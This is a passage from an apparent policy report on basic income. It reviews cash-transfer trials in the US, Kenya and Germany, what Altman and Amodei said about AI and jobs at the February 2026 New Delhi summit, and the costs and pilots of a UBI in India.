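The study is also relevant to the choice between a basic income and unemployment insurance. In either state, someone with the average participant's earnings would receive about $200 a week in unemployment benefit, close to the value of the payments. But the payments lengthened unemployment by much less than past research on unemployment benefits would predict. One likely reason is that people lose unemployment benefit when they find a job, whereas participants who found work kept the $1,000.

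Before publishing, the researchers asked members of the National Bureau of Economic Research to forecast the results. The 43 who answered the employment questions were roughly right on average about hours and jobs, though they slightly underestimated the declines. They wrongly expected higher wages and less job-hunting.

### Spending and health

Recipients' recorded spending rose by $306 a month, about a third of the extra money. The largest part of the increase went on everyday goods and services. Spending on durable goods rose by about 10%, as did spending on education, health and children. The extra spending and the lost earnings together account for only about 60 cents of each dollar. Recipients did not save the rest, so it probably went on purchases that the surveys missed. The researchers' best estimate is that recipients ended with about $1,000 more net debt than the other group, though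 the data are also consistent with a gain of up to $5,000.

Stress, mental health and satisfaction with life improved in the first year, but the gains had disappeared by the second. A companion paper found no improvement in physical health, even in blood tests. Recipients were 4.3 percentage points more likely to report a disability than the other group, in which 31% reported one. This may be because recipients saw more doctors. The difference was no longer statistically significant by the last main survey. Vivalt and colleagues point out that a one-year study would have reached very different conclusions about well-being.

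The answer to Altman's 2016 question about idleness is therefore mixed. Most people kept working, but the payments led their households to do less paid work during the three years.

American pilots as a group had better employment results than this. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review by Kevin Corinth and Hannah Mayhew of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, counts at least 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 randomised trials that published results on employment, cash raised the share of people with jobs by an average of 0.8 percentage points. But only four of those trials paid 500 or more people. The 122 pilots together paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people, an average of at most about $12,000 each, which is a third of what an OpenResearch recipient got. Small payments to small groups will seldom produce a detectable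 change in work, so the average employment result is weak evidence about the effect of a payment large enough to live on.

### Whole villages in Kenya

GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people by mobile phone, runs the largest randomised trial of UBI, in two rural Kenyan counties. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) covers 295 villages, assigned at random to four groups. Two of the five researchers are unpaid directors of the charity.

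| Group | Villages | Payment to each adult |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 44 | $0.75 a day, paid monthly for 12 years |
| Short-term | 80 | The same, for 2 years |
| Lump sum | 71 | About $500 in all, in two instalments |
| Comparison | 100 | Nothing |

Every adult in a paid village qualified, whatever they earned, and a woman who left her husband would keep her payments. The long-term group therefore had something close to a real UBI, though it was limited to 12 years and to individual villages. The payments were small but covered basic food.

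The researchers surveyed the villages nearly two years into the experiment, when adults in all three paid groups had received roughly the same amount. Only the long-term group expected much more money, so differences between the groups come from how people received the money and what they expected to receive later.

Households in the long-term villages worked 62 more hours a year than the comparison group's 2,752, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They worked about 100 fewer hours for wages and about 96 more in their own non-farm businesses. Business revenue minus costs, not counting the family's own labour as a cost, rose by about half across the village, mostly because of shops. Fewer people showed signs of depression.

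The lump sums did at least as much for business as the long-term payments, and the short-term payments did less. Banerjee and colleagues think this is because a shop needs stock before it can earn, and poor villagers find it hard to save or borrow, a problem that a lump sum solves at once. People with ten more years of payments ahead could afford to save up, and they put about $190 more a year into local savings clubs at local prices, against $22 more in the short-term group. Lump sums had also done better in earlier, smaller trials, according to OPB's *It’s one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023). But they did less to relieve depression, perhaps because people had put their money at risk and knew that no more was coming.

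### Single people in Germany

The German trial was much smaller. Mein Grundeinkommen, a campaign group that raffles off basic incomes, paid 107 people €1,200 a month from spring 2021 to spring 2024, and researchers also followed 1,580 similar people who did not receive the money. About 140,000 private donors funded the project, according to *Basic Income Pilot Project*, a web page from DIW Berlin, the economic institute that led the research.

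More than two million people volunteered. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) explains that the researchers accepted only people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone, had between €1,100 and €2,600 a month after tax, and were not on long-term unemployment benefit. They then sorted people into blocks of 32 with similar characteristics and drew two from each block to be paid, plus one more from a randomly chosen block. The payments raised recipients' incomes by 46% to 110%.

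In *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (2025), Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues found that regular cash payments had no effect on whether people had a job. Slightly more people enrolled in training or education, and there was a small shift to part-time work, which could be due to chance. If the shift was real, the state would lose revenue equal to about 7.5% of the payments, or €90 for each €1,200.

The effects on well-being were large and, unlike the American ones, lasted. Mental health improved by 0.31 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the middle of the comparison group to about the 62nd percentile. Life satisfaction rose by 0.43 standard deviations. Eighteen months after the last payment, almost all of the overall gain remained. Recipients said they had saved about a third of the money, and they slept more and saw more of their friends. In the American study, researchers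 ruled out an improvement in mental health of more than 0.03 standard deviations.

Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the results differed because of how much control recipients had over the money. A German recipient had €1,200 to spend alone, whereas an American one typically shared $1,000 with two other people. They also mention Germany's health insurance and stronger safety net. The first explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by giving the same payment to single people and to families in one country.

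### Why the effects on work differ

Regular payments probably did reduce work more in America than in Kenya. Total hours worked by American households fell by 4.8%, while the results from Kenyan villages given long-term payments rule out a fall of more than about 2.6%, allowing for the margin of error. The most obvious reason is that the cash paid for different things. Kenyan villagers could work profitably for themselves but lacked the money to start, so the payments created work as well as making it less necessary. Few Americans on low incomes could open a viable shop with an extra few hundred dollars. An American who wants a better job is more likely to need a qualification or a different employer, and $1,000 a month did not reliably secure either.

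The German and American results may not really differ. About 90% of the German recipients worked, a share similar to the comparison group's, according to The Brussels Times' *Those receiving basic income do not work less*. With only 107 recipients, chance could move that figure by five or six points in either direction. Careful matching and repeated surveys would narrow that range somewhat, but a fall as large as the American one could still have gone undetected.

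If the difference is real, it has too many possible causes to single one out. Nearly all the Germans had jobs, and they had no partner whose wage could make up for theirs. Many of the Americans were already moving in and out of work, so the money could lengthen a gap between jobs without anyone resigning. The American effects were also larger in Texas than in Illinois, so a single figure may mislead even for one country.

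### What the trials could not test

A three-year payment is worth far less than a lifelong one. $1,000 a month adds up to $36,000 over three years, but a 30-year-old who received it until the age of 80 would get $600,000. People may keep a job during a pilot that they would leave if the money were permanent, because they will soon need the wages again. A pilot could therefore understate how much a permanent income would reduce work. It could also overstate the effect, since some people may use the three years to take a break they would otherwise have taken later. In Kenya, two groups that had received the same amount so far made different plans, which shows that expectations matter. Banerjee and colleagues warn against using short pilots to predict the effects of longer policies.

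The time limit affected how people used the money less than economists might have expected. According to standard theory, a 30-year-old who receives a temporary income should spread it over the rest of their life, spending only about a tenth of it in the first three years. The Americans used up nearly all of it as it came, by spending it or working less, much as people with a permanent income might. This gives some reassurance that a temporary trial can show how a permanent income would affect everyday spending, but little evidence of whether people would train for a different career or retire early.

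The American study could not show how paying everyone would change prices and wages, but the Kenyan trial offers some evidence. Wages for hired labour rose, and villagers valued their land about 15% to 20% more highly, though too little land was sold to confirm those values. Consumer prices did not rise detectably, but the estimates were imprecise. A separate Kenyan study that Banerjee and colleagues cite found that lump sums worth 15% of the local economy raised prices by only 0.1%. Both sets of villages could buy goods from elsewhere, and workers from outside took wage jobs that villagers had left. A whole country can rely less on outside goods and workers, so its prices could rise more.

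Donors and research funders paid for these trials, so the recipients did not face the taxes that would fund a national scheme. A tax on wages would give people a further reason to work less, and the American result does not include that effect. This omission matters less for a plan like Altman's in 2021, which did not rely on taxing wages.

Banerjee and colleagues know of evaluations of only two real UBIs, an annual dividend from Alaska's oil fund and a national cash payment in Iran. Both went to whole populations for years, and neither evaluation found that people worked less overall. But Alaska's dividend was about $1,600 in 2019, far too little to replace a wage.

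The largest gap in the evidence is that none of the three trials directly tested the situation Altman and Amodei were worried about. All three took place in economies where people could still find work, and the money came on top of whatever they earned. For someone who has lost a $50,000 salary, $12,000 a year replaces less than a quarter of it. The closest test came when Covid-19 reached Kenya. *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020) found that recipients lost the extra income from their new businesses but still suffered somewhat less hunger, sickness and depression than villagers without payments. This is evidence that cash can act as insurance in a crisis, though the pandemic was temporary.

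The German gains in well-being may not carry over to people who have lost their jobs either. Bohmann and colleagues think the gains were probably so large partly because recipients kept their jobs, which gave them a daily routine and contact with other people.

Defenders of the trials can accept all these limits and reply that the experiments still show how people use unconditional money and whether they stop working, both of which used to be guesswork. The Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed income, gives its answer in the title of *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients*. The evidence supports the view that payments don't cause mass resignation. Even the least favourable of the three trials found that about 4 people in 100 stopped working, and their absence would hardly matter if machines were doing most of the work. The evidence that cash works is much stronger in Kenya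 than in Texas and Illinois, where three years of payments left recipients with more to spend and more free time but no better jobs or lasting gains in health.

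## What Altman and Amodei said in New Delhi, February 2026

Altman and Amodei both said in India that AI would disrupt jobs. Neither basic income nor the evidence on cash payments came up in the transcripts of five of their appearances or in the published accounts of Altman's interviews. Altman wanted as many people as possible to have access to AI and trusted people to find new work, while Amodei wanted companies and governments to pool their data and plan for the disruption together.

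### Amodei's keynote

Amodei spoke first, on the morning of 19 February. According to Digital Watch, his keynote lasted a little over five minutes, and about a fifth of it dealt with the economy. He expected AI models to surpass most people at most mental tasks within a few years. Economic displacement was one of his three main worries, along with AI systems acting on their own and people or governments misusing them.

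Amodei made two modest proposals on jobs. He offered to exchange more information on AI and work with the Indian government, beyond the statistics Anthropic already publishes, such as the Anthropic Economic Index. He also wanted to bring economists, labour leaders and policymakers together to discuss how to adapt. He thought AI would greatly enlarge the economy, in India as elsewhere, but that its speed might cause "a time of disruption" that companies and governments would have to manage together.

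Twenty-four days earlier, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had called progressive taxation the natural response. In New Delhi he did not mention taxes, payments to workers or his forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. The setting probably explains some of this, since he was a guest of the Indian government, had just opened an office in the country and had five minutes to speak. Better data had also come first on his list in January, so the keynote was consistent with the essay, but it left out the measures that would cost anyone much money.

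### Amodei and Nandan Nilekani

About an hour later Amodei joined Nandan Nilekani, who designed Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, and who chairs Infosys, Anthropic's new partner. The moderator, lawyer Rahul Matthan, asked Amodei why he expected superhuman AI so soon but thought its effects on society would take much longer. According to Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026), Amodei replied that companies are slow to adopt new technology, especially in the developing world. He thought AI's economic impact could grow much larger even if the technology stopped improving.

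Slow adoption would give workers and governments more time to prepare, but Nilekani was trying to speed it up. He described an AI service for farmers that took nine months to set up in the Indian state of Maharashtra. Its developers used what they had learned to set up a version in Ethiopia in three months, and one for animal husbandry with Amul, an Indian dairy business, in three weeks. He had just launched an international coalition, which included Anthropic and Google, to package such lessons into 100 "diffusion pathways" by 2030. The three services were meant to help farmers, not replace employees, so they are only a rough guide to how quickly an office could automate. Still, they suggest that a delay of years could shrink to weeks once somebody has worked out how to do it.

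Nilekani warned that the resentment of white-collar workers would wreck AI, as the resentment of blue-collar workers had wrecked globalisation. He proposed showing people AI that improved their health, schooling and earnings. He also cited India's cash transfer system, which he said was the world's largest, as proof that the country could bring technology to a billion people. Nobody on stage suggested using that system to pay people who lost their jobs to AI.

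Amodei agreed that displacement was particularly relevant to India. He wanted to work with Indian companies so that they kept prospering alongside AI developers, and to use philanthropy to spread the benefits. But an outsourcing company could prosper by doing the same work with half its staff. In January Amodei had said he wanted AI companies to steer their customers away from cutting staff this way, and he did not repeat the point in New Delhi.

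He had previously wondered whether AI could raise economic growth in rich countries to 10% a year. He now wondered whether growth could reach 20% or 25% in India, which had plenty of technical talent and room to catch up with richer countries, though he admitted that this sounded absurd. Nilekani said he would be happy with 10%.

Growth that fast would change the argument about income support. An economy growing 20% a year reaches about two and a half times its original size in five years. Workers' combined pay would then fall only if their share of national income dropped by more than about 60%, and the government would have far more to redistribute. Individual workers could still lose their livelihoods during such a boom. Amodei did not estimate how likely it was.

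### Altman's keynote

Altman's speech, early that afternoon, was broader. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he said early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. He said such a system would at some point run a major company better than any executive, including himself. He also said that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity might be inside data centres than outside them. He acknowledged that this was an extraordinary statement and could be wrong.

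Altman mentioned social contracts in a list of matters that he said nobody yet knew how to think about, along with superintelligence in the service of dictators and the use of AI to fight new kinds of war. He was unsure "when and whether" countries would have to consider new social contracts. He asked only for more understanding and a debate across society "before we're all surprised".

That was more tentative than his detailed 2021 plan, and even than his vague October 2025 forecast. In New Delhi he did not say how likely a change was or what it might involve, and he did not return to the subject when he discussed jobs later in the speech.

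He was mostly reassuring about jobs. He expected AI and robots to make many things much cheaper and to speed up growth. He said current jobs would suffer because in many ways it would be "very hard to outwork a GPU", the type of chip that runs AI models. But he said technology had always disrupted jobs and people had always found better things to do. He expected people to keep wanting to be useful, create, compete and gain status.

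This argument from history is incomplete because earlier machines left people with most of the mental work, while the superintelligence Altman was forecasting would not. He partly addressed this by saying that there would still be new jobs because people care much more about other people than about machines. Korinek and Lockwood allow for the same possibility. It is plausible for nurses, teachers and musicians, but an economy that runs on such work needs customers with money to spend, and many of today's customers earn theirs in the jobs that AI would take.

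Altman also hoped that people 500 years from now would look to us like "impossibly rich people playing games" to pass the time. If their work is more like a game, most of their income presumably comes from somewhere else, but Altman did not say where.

Fortune (2026) contrasted Altman's remarks with a week of much gloomier ones. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had said that AI would completely automate white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. A widely shared essay by the AI researcher Matt Shumer had compared the state of the debate to February 2020, just before the pandemic upended the American economy. Altman's forecast for the technology was about as dramatic as theirs, but he was much calmer about its effect on workers.

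Towards the end he said that giving people "tools and wealth" was not enough, because they also needed "agency and power". In context, he was talking about who controls AI, not calling for something beyond a UBI, which is a way of giving people wealth. He contrasted one company or country holding all the power with many people each holding some, and he accepted that the second would involve more mistakes. He did not explain how ordinary people would get this power, and he proposed no vote, share of ownership or seat on a board. He proposed only one institution, an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would coordinate governments on AI and react quickly as circumstances changed, but he gave it no role in jobs or incomes.

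Altman and Amodei seem to agree that money alone is not enough, since Amodei had told Axios the year before that democracy depends on people's economic leverage. But access to AI gives people leverage only if they can use it to do something others will pay for, and that is least certain for the workers most at risk.

### The round table with Modi

Later that afternoon, about 28 chief executives took turns addressing Modi. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics and information technology minister, asked them to be brief. According to Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026), Vaishnaw told Amodei that a picture of him with Altman had already gone viral. The two had refused to clasp hands on stage while Modi and other technology leaders joined theirs.

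Amodei developed the idea from his keynote of tracking the growth and shifts that AI was causing in the Indian economy. He encouraged other AI companies to publish statistics on how people used their models, as Anthropic did, and thought these would complement the government's own data. He said that by sharing their data, companies and governments could strengthen AI's good effects and reduce the disruption.

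Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had just said that AI might have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, and Altman repeated the comparison. He said that no company, person or country was equipped to guide society through such a change, so AI had to reach as many people as possible and countries needed their own approaches. He expected a "huge disruption to many ways of life" and "major things to mitigate", but he did not name any of these things or say who should mitigate them.

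The comparison also weakens his reassurance about jobs. When a transformation is spread over a century, most of the adjustment can happen between generations, as children enter different trades from their parents, but within a decade people have to change trades mid-career, some more than once.

Two other speakers said more than Altman or Amodei about how to share the gains from AI. Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral AI said that everyone needed a share of the value AI creates. He warned that concentrated markets could lead to excessive prices and an "extractive economy", and recommended open-source models, which Mistral makes. The investor Vinod Khosla proposed free AI tutors, doctors and farming advisers for Indians, linked to Aadhaar. His proposal was the closest anyone came to a universal entitlement, but it offered services rather than income, so a family could save money on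 tutoring and still need a wage to pay its rent.

### Altman's interviews

Altman also gave interviews that week. According to Kumar in *OpenAI CEO India Summit focuses on AI jobs and adoption*, Altman told the news agency ANI that AI would definitely affect the job market but that "we'll find better things to do", and Mint published the remarks the day before his keynote.

Altman's longest appearance was on 20 February at Express Adda, The Indian Express's live interview series. The newspaper's Anant Goenka asked him more than 40 questions in an hour. Stellar Moments' *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026) points out that jobs were an especially important subject in a country where 500 million people are under 30 and IT services produce 8% of national output.

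Altman returned to the Industrial Revolution, and accounts differ on the lesson he drew from it. NE Herald's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman says AI will reshape jobs* quotes him as saying that people had panicked about jobs and been "shockingly wrong", and presents this as a dismissal of mass job loss. In Stellar Moments' version, he said that people were shockingly wrong about what the new jobs would be, and that nobody at the time imagined running an AI company or being a YouTube influencer. The second version fits his examples better, but it is a weaker claim, because people can fail to foresee new jobs and still be right to fear losing the old ones.

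Altman expected the change to be huge in the end, but slower than people in the AI industry predicted, because society has a lot of inertia. He also said in the interview that AI itself was advancing faster than he had expected and that the world was not prepared. Amodei had made much the same distinction to Matthan the day before. If both are right, job losses could stay small for several years and then accelerate, and low unemployment in the meantime would be poor evidence that workers were safe.

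Asked which profession was most threatened, Altman named his own, saying that the way he had learned to write software was now effectively irrelevant. He thought fine art was among the safest because prices for art made by people had risen after AI learned to generate images. Krasnova's *I'm not a pessimist* also reports him saying that, on a recent hospital visit, he would have been very unhappy to have a robot look after him instead of a nurse. These examples support his belief that some demand for human work will last, but they give little indication of how many people it could employ. Very few artists make a living from their art, while millions of people in India work in IT.

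He also asked the audience to imagine how many GPUs each person would like working for them. Some people tell him a thousand, which would mean eight trillion GPUs for eight billion people. The idea resembles the universal basic compute he had suggested in 2024, but he used the figure to show how much infrastructure the world might want to build and did not propose giving anyone a share. At the time, the Indian government's shared computing programme had about 38,000 GPUs, or one for every 37,000 Indians.

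His main answer to inequality was again to distribute the technology itself. He said he felt "increasingly radicalized" about this and did not think any other strategy would work. As evidence, he cited start-ups of one to three people doing what had recently required much larger companies. According to Krasnova, he thought that giving many people access to AI would decentralise economic power, and that governments would have to be involved.

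In the start-up example, if three people can do what used to take fifty, it is easier to found a company, but jobs at companies are harder to find. Those three may do very well, and their customers could benefit from lower prices. The other 47 need start-ups of their own or some other source of income, and wide access to AI guarantees neither.

### Amodei and Nikhil Kamath

Amodei made his fullest remarks on jobs from the visit in an interview with the Indian investor and podcaster Nikhil Kamath, recorded in Bengaluru and released on 24 February, after the summit. In the transcript by The Singju Post (2026), he compares AI to a tsunami close enough to see on the horizon, which some people explain away as a trick of the light. He was disappointed that the public had not recognised the risks and that governments had not acted on them.

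Kamath pressed Amodei on India's IT companies. He compared them to the workers who operated early steam engines and asked what would happen when the engine no longer needed an operator. Amodei conceded that AI agents would take over more of the work, but he thought other advantages, such as relationships with clients and knowledge of how institutions function, would become more valuable. He said that when one part of a process gets much faster, the parts that have not sped up become the bottleneck. He gave the example of radiologists. AI now reads scans better than they do, he said, but their numbers have not fallen because they spend more time talking patients through the results. Kamath was not convinced, because he thought an agent might soon maintain the client relationships too.

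Amodei also called comparative advantage "surprisingly powerful". He said that if AI does 95% of a task, a person who does the remaining 5% becomes 20 times more productive, but that it gets harder once AI does 99%.

His arithmetic shows how much more productive each worker becomes, but employment also depends on how much more customers buy. The last column of this table assumes that customers buy five times as much as before and that the AI's part of the job takes no human time.

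| Share of the task left to people | Output per worker | Workers needed for every 100 before |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 250 |
| 10% | 10 times | 50 |
| 5% | 20 times | 25 |
| 1% | 100 times | 5 |

If workers still did half the task, a fivefold rise in demand would create jobs. If they did only 5% of it, the same rise would leave a quarter of the jobs, and keeping them all would require customers to buy at least 20 times as much. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had warned that developers train each new model to fill the gaps left by the last, which would move workers steadily down this table. He was more hopeful with Kamath, whose audience is mostly young Indians who want to start companies.

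He gave them personal advice, suggesting work that involves relating to other people or dealing with the physical world, industries that supply AI such as semiconductors, and critical thinking. In the long run he thought it possible, "maybe even likely", that AI and robots would be better than most people at basically everything. He wanted society to work out how to adapt step by step. That would suit a gradual change, but a change like a tsunami seems to call for preparing beforehand.

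Amodei came closest to discussing redistribution when Kamath asked him whether an AI executive warning about AI was like a rich person who complains about capitalism but could simply stop accumulating wealth. Amodei said a better comparison was a rich person who thinks capitalism is a force for good as long as society deals with problems such as pollution and inequality. He also said he was uncomfortable with how much power had come to a few AI companies "almost overnight, almost by accident". He wanted governments to play a role, but the regulation he described concerned the safety of AI models.

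Kamath told Amodei that people distrust anyone in business who claims to be doing good. Amodei asked him to judge Anthropic by its actions and listed several, including its 2022 decision not to release an early version of Claude. None of them concerned workers' incomes, and in New Delhi Anthropic had offered only data and meetings for workers.

### Whether either man called for a basic income

Neither Altman nor Amodei mentions UBI in the transcripts of their keynotes, the conversation with Nilekani, the round table or the Kamath interview. The accounts of Altman's Express Adda and ANI interviews do not mention it either. A summary can leave out a passing remark, and the Digital Watch transcripts contain obvious mistakes, including "CLODS" for Claude. But a demand for basic income from either man would have been an obvious headline, so it is unlikely that so many accounts would have left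 it out.

The broader claim that they called for a new social deal has a little more support, at least for Altman. He used the phrase "social contracts" before an international audience and thought countries should debate the subject. But someone calling for a new deal would normally say who should owe what to whom, and Altman left open whether countries would need one at all. His firmest demand was for wide access to AI, which could be part of a social contract but is also what OpenAI sells.

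Amodei did not use the phrase in his keynote, but his requests were more specific. He wanted AI companies to publish what they knew, governments to use it to make policy, and labour leaders to take part in the discussion. A government could follow this process for managing a transition and end up with a UBI, wage insurance, retraining or nothing.

Saying that Amodei called for basic income in New Delhi would be particularly misleading, since he had repeatedly said that it would not be enough. The same claim about Altman is easier to understand, because anyone who knew his history with basic income could take the words "new forms of social contracts" to mean it.

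### What the summit adopted on jobs

Amodei's request for data closely matched the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a side agreement among AI developers that Vaishnaw announced. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Indian company Sarvam AI among the signatories. Smaller Indian developers such as BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket also signed, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*.

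Neither of the two pledges concerns income support. The first is to publish anonymised usage data, which the ministry wanted as evidence for policy on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. The second, which IAPP also describes, is to improve how companies test AI in different languages and cultural settings. This could help more Indians use AI but has little to do with job displacement.

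Better data would help in deciding on income support, because Anthropic's October 2025 list of policies depended on knowing how severe the disruption was. But usage records show only part of that disruption. If a software company in Pune stopped hiring graduates because Claude now tests its code, Anthropic would see more requests for testing but not the drop in hiring. If an American bank used Claude for work it used to send to Pune, the activity would be recorded as American even though the jobs were lost in India. To find those losses, the Indian government would have to compare AI companies' figures with its own employment surveys and with export data.

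The Asia Group reports that companies promised to publish their findings by the next AI summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027, so no signatory has missed the deadline as of early December 2026. Publication alone will not show that the pledge changed what companies do, particularly for Anthropic, which was already releasing such statistics when it signed.

Countries separately endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which was non-binding and so could not have obliged any government to pay its citizens an income. Seven working groups prepared the summit's outcomes. One covered human capital, meaning people's skills and training, and others covered economic growth and social inclusion, but none was specifically about supporting people who lose their earnings to AI.

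## Basic income in India and the summit's critics

India could plausibly afford a basic income of about ₹1,000 a month per person. That could double a very poor farming family's income but would hardly help a programmer who had lost a job to AI. Indian economists have therefore mostly discussed UBI as a remedy for poverty, and several of those who worry about AI and jobs prefer other policies.

### The workers at risk

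India has more than 500 million workers. About 72% of them work informally, without a written contract, health insurance or a pension fund, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Social Transformation* (Gupta and Singh, 2026), a paper the Indian think tank EGROW Foundation published the month after the summit. The country has no unemployment insurance on a meaningful scale. The government has registered over 310 million informal workers on a portal called e-Shram, but registering does not entitle them to an income if they lose their work. Gupta and Singh write that a data entry operator in Pune can't claim benefits as a call centre worker in Ohio can.

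AI will not necessarily replace the least protected people first. Business Today's *AI may reshape Indian jobs, but physical work could offer some protection* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs thinks India may lose fewer jobs than other countries because physical work is less exposed, though AI increasingly affects services. More than five million Indians do outsourced call centre and back-office work, and Gupta and Singh give an unsourced projection that their number will fall by 20% to 30% by 2028. Their broader figures are less reliable, because the 188 million workers they put at high risk in "IT / BPO / Services" are the whole services sector, including the teachers and shop workers they also count separately. Job losses in services would still hurt many informal workers, since drivers, cooks and security guards in Bengaluru depend on what software engineers spend.

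New graduates are in a particularly difficult position. Business Today's *India adds 2.6 AI jobs for every role lost* (2026) reports that Nomura found India was adding AI jobs at that rate, but that employers were moving away from hiring graduates in bulk and training them, and wanted people who already had AI skills. Unemployment insurance normally doesn't cover graduates who have never been hired, but a UBI would.

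### The finance ministry's 2017 proposal

In January 2017 India's finance ministry devoted a chapter of its Economic Survey 2016-17 to UBI. The ministry's economists thought existing help often missed the poor. The central government ran about 950 schemes, costing about 5% of GDP. Yet in 2011-12, 40% of the poorest two-fifths of Indians got nothing from the food ration system, and 65% had no card for the rural job guarantee, which offered up to 100 days of paid work a year. A payment to everyone would not require officials to work out who was poor.

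The economists aimed to cut the poverty rate from 22% to 0.45% rather than to zero, because reaching the last few people would cost far more. In 2011-12 the person at that point in the distribution needed another ₹5,400 a year to reach the poverty line of ₹893 a month. Inflation raised this to ₹7,620 by 2016-17, or ₹635 a month for each adult and child. The economists then assumed that a quarter of the population would not receive the payment, which lowered the cost from 6.5% of GDP to 4.9%.

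The scheme left out a quarter of the population, so it was not strictly a UBI, and the ministry called it quasi-universal. The ministry suggested excluding people who owned cars or air conditioners, inviting the rich to opt out, or publishing the names of recipients to embarrass the rich who took the money. A much smaller payment of about ₹2,500 a year would have cut poverty to just under 10% at a cost of 1.6% of GDP.

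The survey also listed what the central government might cut to pay for it.

| Existing spending or tax relief | Share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Subsidies and tax breaks for the middle class | 1.05% |
| Food subsidy | 0.94% |
| Fertiliser subsidy | 0.57% |
| Petroleum subsidy | 0.48% |
| Ten largest schemes | 1.38% |
| About 940 smaller schemes | 2.3% |

Some of these items overlap. Abolishing everything in the first four rows would have freed at most 3% of GDP, so the government would also have had to end about half of its spending on schemes, which included rural roads, school meals and the job guarantee. The economists acknowledged that ending food rations would raise the market price of grain and that shrinking the job guarantee might lower rural wages, but their costing included neither effect. They also worried that politicians would add a UBI to existing programmes instead of replacing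 them, which would make it unaffordable. They concluded that the idea was ready for serious discussion, even if not for implementation.

### What it would cost now

Reworking the sum requires a current figure for GDP. *State of State Finances* (Singh, 2025), a report from the Delhi research group PRS Legislative Research, puts the states' 2025-26 budgets for cash payments to women at ₹1.68 trillion, or 0.47% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about ₹358 trillion. India has at least 1.4 billion people, so three-quarters of the population is at least 1.05 billion. The second row of this table assumes that prices rose by 5% a year for nine years.

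| How the payment changes after 2016-17 | Per person per year | Total cost | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at ₹7,620 | ₹7,620 | ₹8.0 trillion | 2.2% |
| Rises with prices | ₹11,800 | ₹12.4 trillion | 3.5% |
| Stays at 4.9% of GDP | ₹16,700 | ₹17.5 trillion | 4.9% |

The second row is the closest to the original plan, because the payment would buy about the same amount as before. It has become more affordable because the economy has grown faster than prices and population combined, and growth close to the 20% or 25% a year that Amodei wondered about in New Delhi would quickly make it more so. But it would still cost 3.5% of GDP, more than seven times what the states budgeted for women.

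At ₹11,800 a person per year, a family of four would receive about ₹3,900 a month. Gupta and Singh put monthly income at ₹4,000 to ₹12,000 for rural farming households and ₹40,000 to ₹150,000 for urban households with formal jobs in IT and other services. The payment would nearly double the income of the poorest farming families but replace no more than a tenth of what an IT household earns. India could not replace those earnings by raising the payment, because giving everyone ₹40,000 a month would cost almost twice the country's output.

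Insuring the workers most at risk would be far cheaper. If a quarter of the five million outsourcing workers lost their jobs, paying each of them ₹20,000 a month for a year would cost ₹300 billion, less than 0.1% of GDP. Such insurance would still leave out the graduates, and anyone in informal work who could not prove they had lost a job.

### The Madhya Pradesh pilots

India had tested a basic income on a small scale before the ministry wrote its proposal. Between 2011 and 2013 the Self-Employed Women's Association (SEWA), a trade union for women in informal work, ran two pilots in the state of Madhya Pradesh with funding from UNICEF. About 6,000 people in nine villages received the money. According to *India's Basic Income Experiment* (2016), researchers compared eight of the villages with 12 similar ones, and the ninth, a tribal village, with another tribal village. The researchers included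 places where SEWA was active and places where it wasn't, to separate the effect of the cash from that of the union.

According to the magazine Global Dialogue, each adult in the eight villages received ₹200 a month at first and later ₹300. Each child received half as much, paid to the mother or guardian. The tribal village received the higher rates for 12 months. For an adult, ₹300 was about a third of the poverty line.

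Recipients ate better, got better health care and borrowed less, according to Davala, one of the researchers. Another researcher, Standing, reports gains in nutrition and schooling, including for girls. Small farmers worked less for wages and more on their own land, where they grew more. They also borrowed less from moneylenders, who charged 2% to 10% a month. The researchers found no increase in spending on alcohol or tobacco, and drinking fell in the tribal village.

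These results resemble those from rural Kenya, where cash also helped people to work for themselves. But the people who organised the pilots also wrote up the results, including the summary in the ministry's survey. The tribal pilot compared only one village that received cash with one that didn't, so a good harvest or a new road in either could have produced a difference by itself. The pilots are also a poor guide to what an unemployed office worker in a city would do with the money, since someone without land can't spend it on growing crops.

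### Delivering cash to 120 million women

The ministry's plan relied on what Indian officials call JAM: Jan Dhan bank accounts (which the government promoted to people who had no account), Aadhaar identity numbers and mobile phones. The government would pay money directly into accounts linked to people's Aadhaar numbers, leaving local officials little chance to divert it. In 2017, however, nearly a third of adults had no bank account, and only 57% of Jan Dhan accounts were linked to Aadhaar. Reported failure rates for identity checks ranged from 5% in one district of Andhra Pradesh to 49% in Jharkhand. Someone whose check fails may get nothing, even if the scheme is meant to be universal.

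By 2025-26, more than fifteen states were using this system to pay cash to women, according to *Unconditional Women Cash Transfer Programmes in India* (Ghosh and Shagishna K, 2026), a paper published by the Prime Minister's economic advisory council. The schemes reached almost 120 million women and cost about ₹1.7 trillion a year, an average of roughly ₹14,000 per woman. Most select women by age and family income, so they are guaranteed incomes rather than UBIs.

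| State | Payment per month | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| West Bengal | ₹3,000 | ₹360 billion |
| Jharkhand | ₹2,500 | ₹134 billion |
| Karnataka | ₹2,000 | ₹286 billion |
| Maharashtra | ₹1,500 | ₹265 billion |
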